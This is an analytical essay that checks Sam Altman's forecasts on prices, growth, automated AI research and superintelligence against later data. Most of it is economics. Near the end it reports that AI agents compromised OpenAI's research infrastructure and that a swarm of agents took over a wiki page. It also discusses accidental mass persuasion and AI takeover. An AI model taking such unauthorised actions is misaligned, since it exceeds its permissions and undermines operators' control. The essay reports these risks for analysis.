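AI could make food cheaper mainly by cutting costs after food leaves the farm. American farmers receive only about 16 cents of each dollar spent on food, according to the Department of Agriculture. Most of the rest pays for processing, transport, shops and restaurants, which all use a lot of labour. Cowen pointed out that energy might become more expensive in the short run, and Altman had just named natural gas as the quickest way to power more computing. Gas is also the raw material for most nitrogen fertiliser, so AI could raise food prices before it lowers them.

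The Bureau of Labor Statistics measured a 3.1% rise in food prices over 2025, slightly faster than prices in general. Ten years at that rate would make food 36% more expensive. Altman didn't say whether he meant the price on the label or the price relative to wages. If wages grow by 4% a year and food prices by 3%, food becomes easier to afford, and he could claim success on the second reading. One year is weak evidence about a ten-year forecast, since bad weather, animal disease or a new tariff can move food prices by a few per cent.

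Altman and Cowen disagreed most clearly in the interview about healthcare. Altman expected people to spend less on it, because AI would help find cures or cheap treatments for diseases that now require years of expensive care, and would also make care cheaper to deliver. Cowen expected people to spend a lot more and to get a lot for it. He said someone might live to 98 and would have to pay for healthcare all that time.

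Altman and Cowen could both be right. Americans spend roughly $15,000 a year per person on healthcare and live to about 79, which comes to nearly $1.2 million over a lifetime. If AI cut the yearly cost by 10% and people lived to 98, each person would spend less per year but about $1.3 million in total. Old people also need more care, so a country with many more 90-year-olds might not save money even on a yearly basis. Altman's case is strongest for diseases like diabetes, where a one-time cure would replace decades of treatment. But new medical technology has usually led people to spend more, which supports Cowen's view.

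Official figures fit Cowen's view so far, but they predate the interview and so can't test either man's view of AI. American health spending rose by 7.2% in 2024, to $5.3 trillion or 18% of the economy, according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services. Testing a new drug on people typically takes years, so even a cure that AI discovered in 2026 would hardly affect spending before the 2030s. Altman's forecast is also too vague to score, because it has no date and no clear size.

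Altman's view of housing, or at least his emphasis, had changed since 2021. His essay that year described robots that would build a house cheaply on land its owner already had. When Cowen brought up land prices and legal restrictions on building in 2025, Altman agreed that housing looked "super hard". His later position is more sensible, because robots can lower the cost of construction, but much of the price of a home in San Francisco comes from scarce land and restrictions on its use. He expected no direct help from AI "anytime soon", and so far he appears to be right.

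Altman also expected profit margins to fall "dramatically" on most goods and services. He made the forecast while discussing hotels with Cowen, who had used GPT-5 to find nearly all his hotels on a trip through France and Spain, earning OpenAI nothing. Altman proposed charging a commission on bookings, without letting hotels pay for a better recommendation. Cowen replied that travellers could take ChatGPT's recommendation to a simpler, cheaper agent and book there, so OpenAI could charge no more than the cheapest service did.

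Altman accepted and welcomed this. He thought OpenAI would make more money at lower margins, and that the best way to profit from the smartest model was to discover new science. The mechanism is plausible for hotel bookings, insurance and other things that people buy without comparing many offers. It is less plausible for companies that own something scarce, such as a patent or a popular brand, because an agent can't push down the price by comparing sellers when there is only one. Altman gave no date and no measure of "dramatically", so this forecast is also too vague to score.

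His forecast about advertising was more modest, and it came true. By October 2026, more than 100,000 advertisers had used OpenAI's platform, according to Radar Digital.

### Growth

Cowen asked Altman for the best argument that AI was not a bubble. Altman chose the one he found most intellectually interesting, that nobody knows how far intelligence can go beyond the human level or what people could do with it.

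The argument makes very high growth conceivable but doesn't make it likely. It is also a poor answer to the worry about a bubble. Investors in a data centre need customers within the few years before its chips become outdated, and they would not recover their money from a superintelligence that arrived later.

In a January 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cowen estimated that AI would raise economic growth by about half a percentage point a year. An economy that grows by 2.5% a year instead of 2% is about 16% larger after thirty years. Cowen's reason for the estimate is that AI will run into bottlenecks in slow-changing parts of the economy, such as government, education and healthcare. A sufficiently capable AI might find ways around many bottlenecks, but Altman made a similar point to Cowen's when he said that people would be slow to trust an AI in charge.

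The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. This means it grew by about 1.1% in those three months and would grow by 4.3% over a year at the same pace. The government had revised its estimate upwards, partly because businesses were investing heavily in AI.

This evidence is mostly about building AI rather than using it. When a company builds a data centre, the construction work adds to GDP immediately, even if nobody ever uses the building. Imported chips add little, because GDP excludes goods made abroad. Growth from building AI lasts only as long as companies keep spending more each year. Using AI adds to growth by letting people produce more per hour of work, and that gain can continue after construction stops.

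Productivity is therefore the better test of Altman's larger claims. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This was at the low end of its range over the previous two years and close to the average since 1947. Productivity grew by about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, so the latest growth rate is higher by about Cowen's half point. That doesn't prove Cowen right, since other things have changed since 2019, but the increase is much smaller than Altman had in mind.

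Surveys of companies help explain why. A quarter of American businesses use AI, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. AI can't do much for national productivity while most businesses don't use it, but there is a lot of room for growth if the other three-quarters adopt it.

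Official statistics also leave out some of the benefit. More than a billion people use ChatGPT without paying, and GDP doesn't include the value they get from it. Cowen's hotel searches saved him time and perhaps led him to better meals, but added almost nothing to measured output.

Employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income as pay and benefits in the third quarter. The International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Altman had told Cowen that the returns to using AI well would be "surprisingly widely distributed". The falling share is a bad sign for that forecast, and also for his forecast about margins, because part of the money that no longer goes to employees goes to profits. But the share had been drifting down for decades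 before ChatGPT, and the total doesn't show how pay is divided among workers, so a programmer who became twice as productive may have done very well.

*Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) put dates on some of its forecasts about technology, and these have fared better than its vision of prices, since the cheap goods Altman hoped for have yet to appear. He wrote that within five years computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice, and they were doing both long before March 2026. He expected new scientific discoveries by AI to take more than a decade, but in mathematics they came much sooner.

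### The insurer of last resort

Cowen asked whether the government would end up insuring AI companies, as he said it did for nuclear power. American nuclear plants actually buy private insurance and pay into a shared industry fund, though federal law limits what they owe for an accident beyond that. Altman replied that when something becomes large enough, the federal government is in effect its insurer of last resort, "as we've seen in various financial crises". He expected this to happen with AI because of its economic impact, but did not want the government to write AI companies' insurance policies.

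Cowen agreed that the government would inevitably be the insurer of last resort, but worried that it would become the insurer of first resort. If the government covered ordinary losses, companies would have less reason to avoid them. He also mentioned that it was becoming a shareholder in companies such as Intel. Altman could imagine the government getting more involved in AI, but preferred to leave the work to companies.

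On the day the episode came out, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke at a Wall Street Journal conference about a government "backstop" for the financing of AI chips. Under a federal guarantee, taxpayers repay lenders if the borrower fails, so lenders charge less interest. Many people took her remarks as a request for a bailout in advance. Friar wrote within hours that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had made her point unclear. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI.

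Altman then posted that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters", and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad business decisions. He did support government help for building chip factories in the United States. He said his answer to Cowen had been about catastrophes that only a government could deal with, such as a huge AI-assisted cyberattack.

That explanation fits Cowen's question, which was about safety and insurance, better than it fits Altman's answer, which mentioned financial crises and the size of AI's economic impact. A government might step in after a cyberattack, or because AI companies owed so much money that their failure would damage the banks. Altman's words on stage covered both cases, but in a later post he said he did not want the second. He could still expect it, since OpenAI could sincerely oppose bailouts and yet become so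 large that a government felt it had to rescue the company. Only a disaster or a financial crisis would test the forecast.

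## How fast did he expect progress to be, and when did he expect superintelligence?

On Conversations with Tyler, Altman gave no date for superintelligence, but he described how progress could speed up through recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps build a better one. He said that AI might already be helping researchers write code faster and would eventually do automated research. He thought people said too little about the hardware version, in which robots build robots, data centres build data centres and chips design their own next generation.

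Some arithmetic shows why the idea excites people. If the next generation of AI takes 12 months to build, and each generation cuts the wait for the following one by a quarter, the waits are 12, 9, 6.75 months and so on. Their total gets ever closer to 48 months but never passes it, so in theory an unlimited number of generations arrives within four years. But if the remaining problems get harder as fast as the AI gets better, every generation still takes 12 months.

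The hardware loop should be slower than the software loop. Altman told Cowen that hardware has much longer cycle times and needs more capital.

### Energy as the limit

Cowen asked why the world doesn't make more GPUs, the chips that run AI. "Because we need to make more electrons," Altman said, meaning electricity. He expected natural gas to ease the shortage in the short term, and fusion and solar to dominate in the long term.

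Eleven days later, OpenAI said it had plans for about 30 gigawatts of computing at a total cost of about $1.4 trillion, and Altman eventually wanted to add a gigawatt every week, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. At the same cost per gigawatt, adding one a week would cost about $2.4 trillion a year. Each year's additions, running continuously, would use more than a tenth as much electricity as the United States does now.

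The forecast about gas mostly described what was already happening. Gas supplied over 40% of the electricity for American data centres in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). Fusion comes later even on the industry's own schedule. Helion, in which Altman invested, agreed in 2023 to start supplying Microsoft in 2028. Altman thought price would decide whether people accepted fusion. If it cost the same as gas, he said, it might "unfortunately" be hard to sell, but at a tenth of the price it would spread very fast.

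Cowen also asked whether superintelligence might need little computing, which would make the data centres a bad investment. Altman replied that people will always want more computing if it gets cheaper. He worried more that the industry was "chasing a dead-end paradigm" and would have to replace its chips with something like optical computers. The power stations would still be useful.

### The research intern

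On 28 October 2025, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said on a livestream that OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman added, "We may totally fail at this goal." TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as preferring the 2028 target to arguing over a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone.

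OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, declared the first goal met. It defined an intern as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including jobs that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

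An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. If four agents spend a day on the same bug and one of them fixes it, that counts as four agent-workdays. The figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean three extra researchers for each human one, though it may sound that way, as Jungco (2026) observed in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

Spending has a similar weakness, because it doesn't measure how much research gets done. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference (running the models) a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over a working year. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. These sums show that the staff find agents worth using, since few people would keep delegating work to a useless assistant.

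OpenAI's figures on completed tasks are more informative. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Those tasks are also shorter than the "few days" in the definition. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

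Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured the results and published the assessment. A company in that position can settle on a definition after it knows what its system can do, and there are signs that OpenAI did so. In October 2025 Pachocki said that the intern should handle whole packages of work and reliably propose follow-on experiments, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The September definition didn't include proposing experiments, and high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

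An outside test would be stronger evidence because the testers could fix the tasks and the pass mark in advance, keep both from the developer, and publish a failure. Epoch AI's test of November 2026 came closer to this. No model met Epoch's standard for staff on any task, though an intern doesn't have to be as good as a permanent employee. To its credit, OpenAI published the unflattering intervention figure and warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its measurements. The intern forecast came true by OpenAI's own definition, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

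The warning about overall progress follows from the fact that coding is only part of research. If a project takes 100 days, half of them spent writing code, and agents make the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 55 days. Even instant coding would only halve the original time. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, and computing power may matter more as other obstacles disappear.

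The second goal is not yet due, and OpenAI has described it in different ways. The Decoder reported that the original goal was a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent projects. In June 2026 OpenAI wrote only that by March 2028 AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of its research, working with its human researchers. OpenAI could meet this weaker goal without building a fully autonomous researcher. In September it returned to the firmer wording and reported "strong progress".

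### Altman's dates for superintelligence

Altman has talked for years about superintelligence and the singularity, the point at which AI-driven change becomes too fast for people to follow. He usually hedges with words like "may" or "possible."

| When he said it | What he said | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | "Conceivable" that AI exceeds experts in most fields within ten years | By May 2033 |
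| March 2024 | "Quite capable systems" by the end of the decade, possibly sooner | About 2030 |
| September 2024 | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | March 2030 to September 2035 |
| February 2026 | Perhaps "a couple of years" from early superintelligence | About February 2028 |
| July 2026 | The singularity has arrived | Already |
| December 2026 | "On the eve of the singularity" | Soon; no date |

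The first forecast is from *Governance of superintelligence*, a post Altman wrote with his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The second is from the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. It barely counts as a forecast of superintelligence, because Altman said only that people would find the systems remarkable.

The phrase "a few thousand days" comes from Altman's essay *The Intelligence Age* (2024). Counted from the essay's publication, that means March 2030 if "a few" is two, December 2032 if it is three and September 2035 if it is four. Altman also wrote that superintelligence might take longer, so missing any particular date would not prove him wrong. On the livestream, Pachocki similarly thought it possible that superintelligence was less than a decade away.

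In February 2026 Altman told the India AI Impact Summit that the world might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence" (New Kerala). He then said that, if OpenAI was right, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028. Outlook Business reported both claims in the same way. He therefore gave the end of 2028 as the date for the shift in intellectual capacity, not for superintelligence, which he put only "a couple of years" away.

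The two claims differ because enough copies of a mediocre model could together have more intellectual capacity than humanity without any one copy being cleverer than a good professor. The claim about 2028 is also too vague to score, because there is no agreed way to measure intellectual capacity.

His dates moved closer. Even on the shortest reading of "a few thousand days", superintelligence was about four years away when he spoke in India, but he now predicted it in about two. Part of the change may be because he was predicting "early versions", which is a lower standard.

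The two latest statements conflict if the singularity is a single event, since the world can't be about to reach something that arrived five months earlier. They are more consistent if it is a gradual process. Altman said something similar about AGI in October 2025, when he called it a transition rather than a single point. But a gradual singularity with no agreed threshold is of little use as a forecast, because nobody can prove him wrong whether he says "near" or "here" in any given month.

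The December remark comes from a podcast that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz released on the 6th. Altman said "the SF crowd is right", meaning people in San Francisco's technology industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). He expected the next models, with enough computing power, to invent previously impossible things, from new chips to perhaps space elevators. He said he was certain of the trend but couldn't predict the order in which the inventions would come. He also said he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029 (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). That fits the India speech, because someone who expects early superintelligence in 2028 should find 2029 very hard to predict.

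### What outsiders expected

Some independent forecasters now expect progress to be at least as fast as Altman does. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All the forecasters in the update thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. OpenAI's target of March 2028 looks cautious by comparison. The AI Futures Project has no AI model to sell, though it is known for predicting fast progress.

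The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. His forecast is interesting because he had spent a year and a half arguing that today's models are less productive than they look, since they lack basic abilities to learn. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still rejected the idea that a system like GPT-6 could simply take over all office work.

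METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) also provides evidence of acceleration. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its loss is higher the less probability it gives to the correct piece. METR calculated that the loss of OpenAI's base models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training, would suggest a slowdown.

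This is better evidence than a count of agent-workdays because it measures the models rather than how much people use them. But OpenAI supplied the data and used its own code as the test text. The finding supports Altman's claim that progress is speeding up, but it doesn't show when superintelligence will arrive, because a lower loss doesn't translate into a known amount of research ability.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical about how quickly the world will change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will do more to determine how fast its effects are felt. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They also describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable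 answers and on open-ended ones.

Both sides could be right, because a laboratory could build a superintelligence in 2028 while hospitals and schools take another decade to reorganise around it. Their main disagreement is about whether AI research is mostly checkable. It is easy to verify that software runs or that a model's loss has fallen, which supports the case for a fast loop. Choosing which idea should get a month of scarce computing time is much more open-ended, and people at OpenAI still make those choices. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is further from Altman than any of these forecasters, with a median date of 2050 even for AGI.

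### Taking over by accident

In the interview, Altman said most people who think about AI safety worry either that bad people will use AI to do harm or that a misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with people's, will deliberately take over the world. He found a third possibility, that AI models might take over by accident, "much scarier and more interesting".

Altman imagined the whole world talking to one model, which would keep learning from those conversations while people kept learning from it. The model would gradually convince everyone of something, without any intent to. He thought OpenAI could deal with the danger to people close to a psychotic break, but this kind of persuasion wouldn't require anyone to be in that state. He remembered someone telling him never to believe he was immune to propaganda, because "they just haven't found the right thing for you yet".

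The worry is more plausible at ChatGPT's scale. If a billion people ask their friends for advice, many of the friends' mistakes cancel out because they differ, whereas a single model gives everyone the same slant. If it changed the minds of 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users on some question, that would be 12 million people, enough to decide many elections.

Cowen replied that as a professor he finds people "pretty hard to persuade". Altman said, "I hope you're right."

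*Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives both Altman and Cowen some support. In the experiment, about 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. Most people kept their preference, as Cowen would expect, but a few points from one short conversation is a lot when people talk to a chatbot every day.

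However, the researchers had told the chatbots to persuade, so the experiment tested deliberate persuasion. Altman's scenario would be much harder to test, because researchers would have to follow people for years and separate the model's influence from that of everyone around them, who may be using the same model. Competition offers a little protection, since people who use several companies' models are less exposed to the slant of any one, unless the models all learned it from similar data.

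OpenAI's problems in 2026 looked more like the risk Altman found less interesting. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that a different swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki page, and that the company had failed to disclose this. Both incidents involved AI agents taking unwanted actions on computers without subtle persuasion, though neither came near a takeover of the world.

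### What to type into a superintelligence

Cowen ended by asking Altman which problem he would most like an expert to help him resolve. Altman described a superintelligence that is finished, safety-tested and about to improve itself and launch probes to the stars, and asked what prompt someone should type in before it starts. He had no answer himself. He had thought of the question when an acquaintance who was going to meet the Dalai Lama offered to ask him something on Altman's behalf.

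The question assumes that engineers have solved the technical problem of making the system do what people ask. People must still decide what to ask for and who gets to write the prompt. "Cure every disease" leaves out nearly everything people care about, while "do what is best for humanity" lets the machine decide what is best. OpenAI has since written that AGI must be "democratically governed", but a vote on the prompt would need some way to reconcile the wishes of eight billion people.

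Altman told Cowen that people would "still be able to supervise" the system. By December 2026 he was less sure. Sanders quoted him as saying that his confidence that someone could start full recursive self-improvement without anything going wrong for people was "not super-high". He wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go, and on how much smarter than people AI could become, because things that people can't understand may be harder to control. He called himself a natural-born accelerationist who had reached this conclusion reluctantly, and said that the limit on intelligence need not last forever, since people would get smarter too.

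A limit would have to be broad to work. In August 2026, security restrictions on Astra cut the computing power that OpenAI gave to one kind of training and experiments on that class of model by 59.2% in a week. Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. A cap on one model or one company might similarly send the work elsewhere. Altman was asking for common limits across the laboratories, which would deal with part of this problem.

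### Did they assume the world would stay normal?

Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Altman and Cowen avoided discussing existential risk, the danger that AI kills everyone or permanently ends human control. He meant each of his own comments on the interview to be read with an implied "assuming normality."

When Altman spoke to Cowen, his published range for superintelligence was roughly 2030 to 2035. He predicted that over the same years a state university degree would lose value slightly faster than before. He also expected food to get cheaper within a decade, a period that includes those years. If superintelligence arrives in 2030, a slightly faster decline in the value of a degree is an oddly modest prediction for 2035. The forecast makes sense only if superintelligence comes late or changes little at first, and Altman didn't say which he had in mind.

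Altman briefly mentioned the existential risk of an AI that deliberately takes over the world, but said another danger interested him more. He also agreed with Cowen that an agent able to copy itself across the internet and empty bank accounts might need "some oversight".

But Altman never mentioned extinction in Berkeley, and Cowen didn't ask him about it. He had been much blunter in 2023, when he signed a public statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, and said that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", as Capital Brief recalled. By the summer of 2025 he had become more guarded. When the comedian Theo Von asked what frightened him about AI, he talked about GPT-5 doing something he couldn't do himself, and about the mental health of heavy users.
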